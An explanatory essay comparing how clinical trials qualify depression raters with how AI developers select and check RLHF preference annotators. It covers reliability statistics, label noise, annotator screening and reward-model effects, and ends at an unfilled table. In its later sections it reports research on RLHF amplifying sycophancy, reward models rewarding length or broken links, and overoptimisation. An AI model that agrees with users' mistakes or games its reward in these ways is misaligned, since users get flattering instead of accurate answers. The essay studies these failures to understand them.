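# What rater qualification in clinical trials teaches about selecting preference annotators

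## What do clinical raters and preference annotators do?

A rater in a clinical trial assesses patients and scores their condition on a fixed scale. Psychiatry depends heavily on raters, because no blood test or scan shows how depressed someone is. Most of a drug company's evidence that an antidepressant works consists of scores that raters gave after talking to patients. For decades, the organisations that run such trials have screened and trained their raters, tested them before letting them score real patients, and checked them again during the trial.

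A preference annotator's job looks quite different. The annotator reads two AI-written responses to the same request and picks the better one. AI developers collect these choices in large numbers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any response. They then use the scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

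Clinical raters and preference annotators both serve as measuring instruments. People differ from one another, misread instructions and change their standards over time, and clinical researchers have published a good deal on how far training and checking can reduce these problems. Whether their findings are useful to AI developers depends on how similar the two jobs are in detail.

### One depression trial

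*Efficacy and safety of zuranolone in Japanese adults with major depressive disorder* (Kato, Nakagome and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical antidepressant trial. Zuranolone is a capsule that patients take once a day for two weeks. The sponsor (the organisation responsible for a trial, usually the drug's developer) was the Japanese company Shionogi. The trial ran at 70 medical institutions, or "sites", across Japan.

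To enter, adults with major depression had to score at least 22 on the 17-item Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D) and at least 15 on a questionnaire they filled in themselves. Entry thresholds like these keep out people whose symptoms are too mild to improve much. Two-thirds of the patients in the analysis had HAM-D scores of 22, 23 or 24, at or just above the minimum.

A computer system randomly assigned 412 patients, 207 to zuranolone and 205 to a placebo, a matching capsule with no drug in it. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the staff were supposed to know who was taking which. But dizziness affected 12.2% of patients on zuranolone during treatment and 1.0% on placebo, so a rater who heard about a dizzy spell could reasonably have guessed that the patient was taking zuranolone.

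Depressed patients in trials tend to improve whatever they take, so a drug's response rate has to be compared with a placebo group's. *Agomelatine as adjunctive therapy with SSRIs or SNRIs for major depressive disorder* reports a trial in which every patient took a standard antidepressant and then added either a second drug or a placebo. HAM-D scores improved enough to count as a response in 60% of the patients who added the second drug and 65% of those who added the placebo.

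The rater interviews the patient at each visit. *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) recounts that Max Hamilton published the HAM-D in 1960 to measure severity in hospital patients already diagnosed with depression. It became the most widely used scale of its kind. A HAM-D interview takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes. In the version described in *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, the interviewer asks about 14 of the items in order and scores the other three by observing the patient.

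Each item has its own short scale. For guilt, according to *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping*, 0 means absent, 1 self-reproach, 2 rumination over past errors, 3 delusions of guilt, and 4 hearing accusatory voices. The higher scores are fairly clear, but the lower ones take judgment. A patient who says she has let her family down, and thinks about it most evenings, could be a 1 or a 2. The rater scores 17 items this way and adds up the scores.

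Even the scale's maximum total is not fully settled. *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* gives it as 52, but the item ranges listed there add up to 50. Some versions score agitation up to 4 instead of 2, which would account for the difference. Many versions exist, and researchers rarely specify which one they used.

The main alternative is the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). *A cross-cultural comparison study of depression assessments conducted in Japan* (Targum, Nakagawa and Sato, 2013) explains that its designers started with 65 symptoms and kept the ten that changed most with treatment. Raters score each item from 0 to 6, for a total of up to 60. The scale was first published without suggested questions, and *New ways to cope with depression* gives this as its reason for using a later structured interview guide.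 Without a guide, two raters can give different scores because they heard different answers, as well as because they judged the same answers differently.

Videotaped interviews separate these two sources of difference. Targum and his co-authors showed raters two taped interviews in which volunteers played depressed patients. For the first tape, 34 Japanese raters gave an average MADRS total of 33.3, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. A group of 23 American raters, who followed the same interview through subtitles, averaged 33.6 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The averages were close, but scores within each group had a spread of three to four points, which came entirely from the raters because they all watched the same patient.

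In the zuranolone trial, raters scored patients before treatment, on days 3, 8 and 15, and then weekly until day 57, producing about 3,800 HAM-D totals. The main result was the average change by day 15. Scores fell by 7.43 points on zuranolone and 6.23 on placebo, a difference of 1.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 2.32). Kato and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups from day 22 onward. A regulator or doctor judging whether the drug works will look first at the 1.20-point difference at day 15, and [error in the ratings can shrink or distort it](#).

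### One preference judgment

A preference annotator has to say which of two responses is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, shows two poems that leading models wrote in February 2025 when asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an uplifting line about the ocean in the fish's heart. The other is looser and plays on the idea that a goldfish has a three-second memory.

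The annotator usually answers on a scale. On a five-point version, the ends mean that one response is much better and the middle means a tie. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the annotator had to choose. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers generally reduce the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model, marking one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". A strong preference and a very slight one then get the same labels.

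The label "chosen" means only that the annotator thought one response was better than the other. Both may be good, or both may contain errors. The HAM-D differs because a rater scores one patient at a time and 0 means no symptoms.

To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that an annotator prefers A is:

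exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

When the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 if A's score is one point higher and to 0.88 if it is two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions. A reward score of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score.

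During training, the reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the annotator's actual choice. Training then adjusts the model to raise this probability. After enough pairs, the model can score responses that no annotator has seen.

The last stage does not involve annotators. The model in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. After many repetitions, whatever the annotators tended to favour, for good reasons or bad, [can become a tendency of the finished model](#). Developers also use AI models instead of human annotators for some judgments. The proportion of human to AI judgments used to train the latest models is not public.

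### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree when they judge the same cases. Intra-rater reliability is how closely one rater agrees with their own earlier judgment of the same case. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, stress that only the time of the judgment should differ in an intra-rater study. A live patient may get better or worse between judgments, so a recording works better. This is easy to arrange with preference annotators, since a developer can give them the same pair of responses again a month later.

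Neither kind of reliability establishes validity, which is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure. The HAM-D has three items on insomnia, worth up to six points together, so a drug that helps people sleep can lower the total without improving their mood. Zuranolone made more patients sleepy than the placebo did, and scores on a separate insomnia scale also fell further in the zuranolone group. Insomnia is part of depression, and the trial does not show that better sleep explains the whole benefit. But even perfect agreement among the raters would not settle how much of the benefit came from better sleep.

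Preference data has the same weakness. Lambert lists length and formatting among the features known to sway annotators. If every annotator favors the longer response, agreement will be high, and the reward model will learn to give longer responses higher scores.

### Kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. It has an obvious flaw, which is that two people who answer at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could have achieved above chance:

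kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during birth as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 (70%), and the kappa was 0.55.

If two preference annotators judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 75, their kappa depends on how often each picks response A.

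| | Each picks A 50% of the time | Each picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance that both pick A | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |
| Chance that both pick B | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.32 = 0.22 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.22, despite the same overall rate of agreement, is easier to understand from the pairs where at least one annotator picked B. The annotators agree on 60% of those pairs when each picks A half the time, but on only 23% when each picks A 80% of the time. In the second case, most of their agreement consists of both picking A.

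The meaning of the lower figure depends on why the annotators pick A so often. Perhaps A is always on the left of the screen and both have got into the habit of clicking there. Or perhaps A always comes from a newer model and really is better four times out of five, in which case they are doing their job well. Kappa is the same in both situations because it depends only on how often each answer occurs. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes this criticism, noting that raters may give one answer most of the time because they correctly recognise that most cases belong there. A developer can tell which explanation is right by shuffling the positions of the two responses. Vanbelle and her co-authors recommend reporting the plain percentage alongside kappa, and advise against the popular tables that label kappa values "fair" or "good".

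### The intraclass correlation

Kappa suits categories. For scores such as a HAM-D total, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start by treating each score as a sum of three parts: the average for the whole population, the amount by which this patient truly differs from that average, and error. In the simplest case the ICC is then:

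ICC = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, the ICC is 0.5. Values above 0.8 or 0.9 are commonly considered good or excellent, but the ICC needed depends on what the scores are for.

The ICC falls when patients are more alike, even if the raters are just as accurate, because the true differences between patients shrink while rater error stays the same. In the zuranolone trial, the standard deviation of HAM-D totals was about 2 points at the start, when every patient had to score 22 or more, and about 7 by day 57, when some had recovered and others had not. Suppose rater error had a standard deviation of 1.5 points throughout (an invented figure). At the start, error would account for 2.25 of the total variance of 4, giving an ICC of about 0.44. At day 57, it would account for 2.25 of 49, giving an ICC of about 0.95.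 This calculation is rough, because requiring a minimum rated score also selects patients whose scores were too high by mistake.

An ICC therefore depends on which patients were rated and how it was calculated. In *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy*, four raters scored videos of the same ten patients on the HAM-D, and the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.96. The standard conversion gives about 0.86 for a single rater, which is the more relevant figure for a trial because usually only one rater scores each patient.

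It also matters whether the ICC counts a constant gap between raters. If one rater always scores three points higher than another, the two rank patients identically. The "consistency" form of the ICC ignores that gap, while the "absolute agreement" form includes it. With an entry threshold of 22, the gap determines whether some patients get into the trial.

Preference annotators also have to judge similar cases. Lambert describes being shown two ChatGPT responses that were very close in content. Annotators who see many such pairs will often disagree and have a low kappa, because neither response is much better than the other. Giving the same people pairs in which one response is plainly worse would raise their kappa without any training.

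### Real severity and mere preference

Both systems combine many people's judgments into one number, either the trial's estimate of a drug's benefit or the reward model's score for a response. The clinical formula, however, includes a term for the patient's true difference from the average. It assumes that each patient has a real severity, which raters measure with some error. Whether a patient woke at four every morning last week is a matter of fact, even though the designers of a scale decide which symptoms count as depression and how heavily. An expert panel can watch a tape and agree on a reference score, and a rater whose score differs from it by eight points has probably made a mistake.

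Some preference judgments work the same way. If one response to a maths problem is right and the other is wrong, an annotator who prefers the wrong one has made an error. But if 60% of annotators prefer the rhyming goldfish poem, the other 40% may not have missed any fact about the poems, and the figure may describe only the annotators' tastes. Lambert even says that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer to use. Yet the Bradley-Terry formula treats the maths problem and the poem the same way, and the reward model gives each response a single score. So before borrowing a clinical method for reducing disagreement, a developer needs to know whether the disagreement [is error](#).

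## How does a rater's judgment change a trial result or a reward model?

If raters disagree only because of random error, they score some patients too high and others too low. Over a few hundred patients, these errors largely cancel out in the averages, but they still make a trial less likely to detect a drug that works.

### Random error in a trial

In a hypothetical trial, the patients' true HAM-D totals at the final visit have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the drug lowers the average by 2.4 points. Statisticians usually express such effects in standard deviations, so the true effect is 2.4 / 6 = 0.4 standard deviations.

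Now suppose the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. This is realistic because when raters scored the same taped interview for Targum and his co-authors, their scores had a spread of three to four points, although that was on the MADRS. Variances add, so the recorded scores have a variance of 36 + 9 = 45 and a standard deviation of 6.7. The drug still lowers the average by 2.4 points, but this is now 0.36 of a standard deviation.

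The reliability, R, is then 36 / 45 = 0.8, using the simple form of the ICC (true variance over total variance). Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive the general rule for comparing a treatment group with a control group:

observed effect = true effect × √R

They wrote the paper partly because several other researchers had claimed in print that low reliability matters only when comparing individuals, not groups.

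The number of patients a trial needs depends on the square of the observed effect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real), each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (observed effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Squaring √R gives R, so the number of patients the trial needs is the number it would need if ratings had no error, divided by R.

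| Reliability | Observed effect | Patients needed per group | Power with only 98 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 98 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 123 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 196 | 51% |

The last column shows what happens when a sponsor plans for perfect ratings and doesn't get them. At a reliability of 0.5, the trial has about an even chance of missing a drug that works. In *Effects of Interrater Reliability of Psychopathologic Assessment on Power and Sample Size*, Müller and Szegedi (2002) warn of such false negatives in schizophrenia and depression trials and say that these errors raise ethical questions. They advise sponsors to use measured reliability when planning a trial. Perkins, Wyatt and Bartko examined the effects of measurement error earlier, in *Penny-wise and pound-foolish* (2000).

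Berendsen, Verdegaal and colleagues (2020), in *An old but still burning problem*, cite that paper and estimate that raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the required sample by about 40% (the formula gives 37.5%). They also argue that planners generally leave measurement error out of their calculations. Whether they do depends on where their standard deviation comes from. A standard deviation taken from an earlier trial already includes that trial's rater error, so dividing by R would count the error twice. The sample will still be too small if the new raters are less reliable than the earlier ones.

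Readers of a published trial can rarely check how reliable its ratings were. Berendsen and colleagues reviewed 179 double-blind antidepressant trials published since 2000. Only eight reported a reliability coefficient, and 50 mentioned rater training. Some of the others may have measured reliability without publishing it, but people outside the trial can't tell how much of a disappointing result came from the ratings.

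Random rating errors don't change the average difference in points, as *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* points out, provided that the outcome is a continuous score and the analysis is linear. But they do shrink the difference in a yes-or-no outcome, such as the share of patients who "responded", which many trials also report. Suppose 60% of patients on the drug and 40% on placebo truly responded, and rating errors put a random 10% of patients in the wrong category. The recorded shares are then 58% and 42%, so the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 16. A preference label is also a yes-or-no outcome, so random errors shrink differences in preference rates in the same way.

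### Averaging several raters

One remedy is to have several raters score each patient and take the average. If their errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Averaging the scores of three raters who each have a reliability of 0.5 raises the reliability to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the trial needs 131 patients per group instead of 196. Five raters reach 0.83 and ten reach 0.91, so each extra rater adds less than the one before. The formula fails if the raters share a source of error. If all three watch a recording of an interview in which nobody asked about sleep, averaging their scores won't recover the missing answer.

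*Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size* gives some evidence that the savings follow this pattern, using data from a trial in rheumatic diseases that repeated measurements of the same patient rather than adding raters. Three measurements cut the required sample by 21% on average, and five cut it by 27%. With a single-measurement reliability of 0.67, Spearman-Brown would predict 22% and 26%. For fatigue and self-care, though, the fourth and fifth measurements slightly increased the sample needed.

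Whether averaging several ratings saves money depends on how much a rating costs compared with the thing being rated. With three raters per patient, the trial needs 393 ratings per group instead of 196, but 65 fewer patients, and patients usually cost far more than ratings. For AI developers, a new pair of responses costs very little to generate and most of the money goes on labels, so it can make sense to label three pairs once each instead of one pair three times. But with only one label per pair, developers can't tell whether another annotator would have disagreed.

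### Random error in preference labels

Let q be the share of annotators who would choose response A if nobody made a mistake, and suppose that slips of attention flip each label with probability p. The recorded share is:

q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

This rearranges to:

q′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2p)(q − 0.5)

If annotators record the opposite of the true preference with probability p, the margin over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2p. If 80% really prefer A and p is 0.2, the recorded share is 68%, so the margin falls from 30 percentage points to 18.

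As a result, the reward model learns a smaller difference between the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response preferred with probability q scores log(q / (1 − q)) higher than the other, so an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 and a 68% preference to a gap of 0.75. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a toy experiment with a single pair whose better response was known. With 20% of the labels flipped, the reward model's predicted preference for the better response settled near 80% instead of 100%. With 40% flipped, it settled near 60%.

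Random flips make the order of the two responses harder to detect, but they reverse it only if p exceeds 0.5. The sampling error in a share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin 0.6 times as large takes 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. The table shows this for a pair in which 70% of annotators truly prefer A. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to detect that preference at the trial's 5% significance level and 80% power.

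| Labels flipped | Recorded preference for A | Labels needed, relative to no error | Approximate labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1 | 49 |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6 | 77 |
| 20% | 62% | 2.8 | 136 |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 | 306 |
| 40% | 54% | 25 | 1,225 |

Developers don't normally collect 49 labels for one pair, and the reward model instead learns from many similar pairs. But the same multiplier appears in theoretical work on this kind of training. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They proved an upper limit on the error for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The limit is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2p) and falls with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it the same takes 1 / (1 − 2p)² times as many labels as it would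 without flips.

Suppose every pair has a right answer, response A is the right answer in half of the pairs, and two annotators each err independently on 20% of them. The annotators will agree on 68% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.36. In this simple case, the developer can divide the number of labels needed without errors by kappa, just as the trial formula divides by R. The developer therefore needs about 2.8 times as many labels.

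In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 paid participants judged pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. The disagreement may not all be error, since many of the pairs were probably close and people may have wanted different things from the answers. If it were all error, and both sets of labels were equally bad, about a third of each would be wrong and the developer would need roughly eight times as many labels as it would with error-free labels.

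### Experiments with wrong labels

Several researchers have deliberately corrupted preference labels to measure the effect on reward models. Wang and colleagues flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, one of helpful dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained reward models on the results. A chatbot then wrote 20 responses to each request, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N. GPT-5 compared that pick with the chatbot's default response. A win rate of 50% means the reward model's picks were no better than the defaults.

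| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

The last column uses a training formula that Wang and colleagues designed to allow for randomly flipped labels, and it recovers some of the lost points in every row. The original labels, used in the first column, also contain an unknown number of mistakes. When a further 20% of labels were wrong, Llama lost two or three points, while Qwen lost about eight on dialogues and five on summaries.

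*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline in accuracy as the share of arbitrary labels grows. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so it does less harm than a flipped one. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels arbitrary, 76% with half, 72% with three-quarters and 53% with all of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

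Accuracy can stay nearly unchanged while wrong labels damage a reward model. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models of two sizes. For the smaller model, the average score gap between the better and worse responses halved once 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at 33%. (The flip formula gives a halving point of 25% for close pairs and lower for one-sided ones.) Yet with 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Accuracy only measures which response scored higher, so the gap can shrink a lot before accuracy changes much. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily overlook a batch of careless annotators.

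Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 requests, and scored the choices with the undamaged model. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the choices were no better than random. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

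All these experiments spread the errors evenly, and real annotators probably don't. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous requests produce more disagreement, so no single value of p fits a whole dataset. Wu tested an extreme case of uneven error. Swapping every label in the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Two datasets with the same overall error rate can therefore produce very different reward models. The test doesn't show that ordinary uncertainty about close pairs is as harmful, because an annotator who guesses on a close pair is wrong only about half the time.

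### Who is selected

So far it has made sense to call some of the labels wrong. Now suppose that every annotator reports exactly what they prefer. One response to a medical question is cautious and tells the user to see a doctor, and the other gives a direct answer. Of the annotators, 70% choose the cautious response 40% of the time, and the other 30% choose it 90% of the time. Across the whole pool, the preference for caution is:

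0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.55

The developer introduces a screening test, and it removes half of the more cautious group. Perhaps the staff who wrote the test's reference answers like directness. Out of every 100 annotators, 85 remain, and the preference for caution among them is:

(0.70 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.90) / 0.85 = 0.488

The reward model now learns to score the direct answer higher, though nobody changed a judgment. The score gap has gone from 0.20 in favour of the cautious answer to 0.05 in favour of the direct one. Random error could have reversed the preference only by flipping more than half the labels. Collecting more labels wouldn't help either, because even a million would only give a more precise estimate of the 48.8%.

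A comparable change in a trial's raters would usually matter much less. If 30% of the raters score every patient three points higher than their colleagues do, and the sponsor drops half of them, average scores fall by about the same amount on the drug and on placebo, because a computer assigned patients to the two groups at random. The difference between the groups hardly changes. Dropping those raters could still affect which patients enter the trial, since raters who give lower scores will put fewer people over the entry threshold.

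### Errors that everyone shares

The placebo group also protects a trial from many errors that all raters share. If every rater scores three points too high, subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the error. A shared error distorts the result only when it affects one group more than the other. In the zuranolone trial, dizziness that revealed who was taking the drug, or the HAM-D's insomnia items, could have had this effect.

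Comparing two responses protects more narrowly. An annotator in a bad mood may think less of both responses and still choose the better one. But if annotators favor a feature that only one response has, such as greater length or flattery, the comparison doesn't cancel that bias. The bias enters the labels, and the reward model cannot distinguish it from quality.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who review distressing material for long periods might come to favour warmer, more validating answers. If individual annotators shifted in different directions, the effect would average out like random error. If the same working conditions shifted a whole workforce in one direction, the bias would survive averaging, and agreement checks would miss it because the annotators would still agree with each other. This is a hypothesis, and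 the paper contains no measurements of the effect.

### Optimising against the score

If a trial overstates a drug's benefit by half a point, regulators and doctors get a wrong number, but the drug itself stays the same. Ratings do change a chatbot, because training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including any flaws.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard idealised formula for the outcome of RLHF:

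new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the optimisation. We can apply the formula to the cautious and direct answers by assuming that the chatbot gave each half the time before training.

| Strength β | Cautious answers, full pool of annotators | Cautious answers, after the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
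| 1 | 55% | 49% |
| 10 | 88% | 38% |
| 50 | over 99% | 9% |

At an optimisation strength of 1, the chatbot reproduces the annotators' split. With stronger optimisation, it gives the slightly preferred answer nearly all the time. The screen moved the annotators' preference by six percentage points, and at a strength of 10 it moves the chatbot's behaviour by fifty points. Real training is messier, but the direction of the effect is general. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(β × score).

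Their own example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's first reply, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

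Shapira and colleagues then used those reward models for best-of-N selection. Choosing from more responses made the chatbot agree with the user's mistake more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and made it more truthful on the others. The experiment shows that the difference in scores predicts how behaviour will change. It is weaker evidence about the source of that difference, because nobody traced it to particular annotators. Shapira and colleagues do cite earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

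A drug company that tests many compounds and develops those with the best HAM-D results is also selecting on a flawed score, and may end up with more drugs that help people sleep. But it chooses among a limited number of compounds, over years. An RLHF run can score a very large number of responses and adjust the chatbot after each batch.

### How much data and how much optimisation

Even when raters share no bias, a reward model trained on limited data makes mistakes, and strong optimisation pushes a model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that as optimisation moves a model away from its starting behaviour, the true quality of its responses first rises and can then fall, while the reward model's scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

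In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the quality of the responses a reward model picks depends on the number of preference labels used to train it. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of annotators, so the "true" quality of every response was known. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the larger model's comparisons, then had the smaller models pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new requests.

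Both their theory and their results point to the same rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting behaviour, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

A developer should therefore increase optimisation only in line with the logarithm of the dataset's size. More data also brings sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

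The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise to the labels so that 34% contradicted the 70-billion-parameter model's scores. They generated the noise with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which put most of the errors on close pairs, where they matter least. Still, the result suggests that a developer with plenty of data can tolerate random error. At a 20% flip rate, 300,000 labels are equivalent to about 108,000 perfect ones by the flip formula, which would lower √(log M) by about 4%. This estimate roughly combines two separate results, and a small dataset would lose more.

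None of this applies to a bias that the annotators share. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the stand-in for the annotators also judged quality, so its preferences were right by definition. In a small test, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with directional ones, which depend on length and create a false preference for shorter responses. One existing method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were biased in this way. The paper's new method declined more smoothly.

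Developers can also ask their annotators to judge the chatbot's latest responses during training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this research, repeating the process slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the last. The new labels can correct the reward model's own mistakes, but if they come from the same pool of annotators, chosen with the same screen, they will contain the shared preferences found in the old ones.

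## How do AI developers choose and check preference annotators?

In papers from 2020 to 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described how they found and tested annotators and checked their work. NVIDIA has since released preference data along with the instructions its annotators followed.

### Recruitment and screening, 2020 to 2023

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In an earlier project, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this time the researchers wanted annotators whose judgments matched their own.

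Stiennon and colleagues began by judging many pairs of summaries themselves. They also hired a few annotators to judge pairs, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. They found more annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the labelling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of pairs. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on the project, annotators had to reach a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers, who don't report either figure.

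Clinical raters train in much the same way, by comparing their scores with an expert panel's. But the panel is trying to judge how ill a patient really is, whereas Stiennon and colleagues define a good summary as one that is good "according to our judgments", so an annotator who disagreed with them was wrong by definition.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had a broader task: training a model, InstructGPT, to respond to almost any written request, including some on sensitive subjects. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They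 treated these cutoffs as flexible and made the final choice subjectively.

OpenAI also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. It could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used their answers to look for a team that could together cover many groups.

OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed the instructions both times could therefore choose different responses. In a clinical trial, this would be like changing how raters score the HAM-D between the first visit and the last.

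Anthropic screened people very differently. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) recruited mainly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They guessed that workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well, so they spot-checked the workers' writing and didn't filter anyone by agreement. They largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

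When the researchers were choosing which workers to keep, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. Each supplied 4% on average, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the reward model. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to score responses with links higher, even when the links don't work.

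Meta set the most elaborate tests. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, list four:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, with at least 80% agreement with Meta's criteria
- 31 questions on grading and ranking responses, with more than 26 answers matching those of Meta's team
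- a writing test in which candidates answered at least 6 of 18 prompts

Meta's third test requires annotators to match at least 27 of its 31 answers, or 87%. In OpenAI's summary project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Someone who matched Meta's answers 73% of the time would pass about one time in twenty. Either Meta chose questions with clearer answers than ordinary preference pairs, or it selected people whose tastes were unusually close to its own team's.

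Preference annotators may not all have taken these tests. Meta used them to select people for its "different data collection tasks". *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, treats them as tests for people who write example responses and leaves open whether preference annotators took them too. Two of the tests included ranking, so preference annotators plausibly did.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta reported how many candidates failed screening, or how the preferences of those who failed differed from those of the people who passed. A screen can reverse the majority preference in a pool of annotators, and outsiders can't check whether any of these screens did.

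### How often annotators agreed

The table shows the main agreement rates from these projects. The kappas are approximate because they assume that people chose each response half the time.

| Who judged the same responses | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
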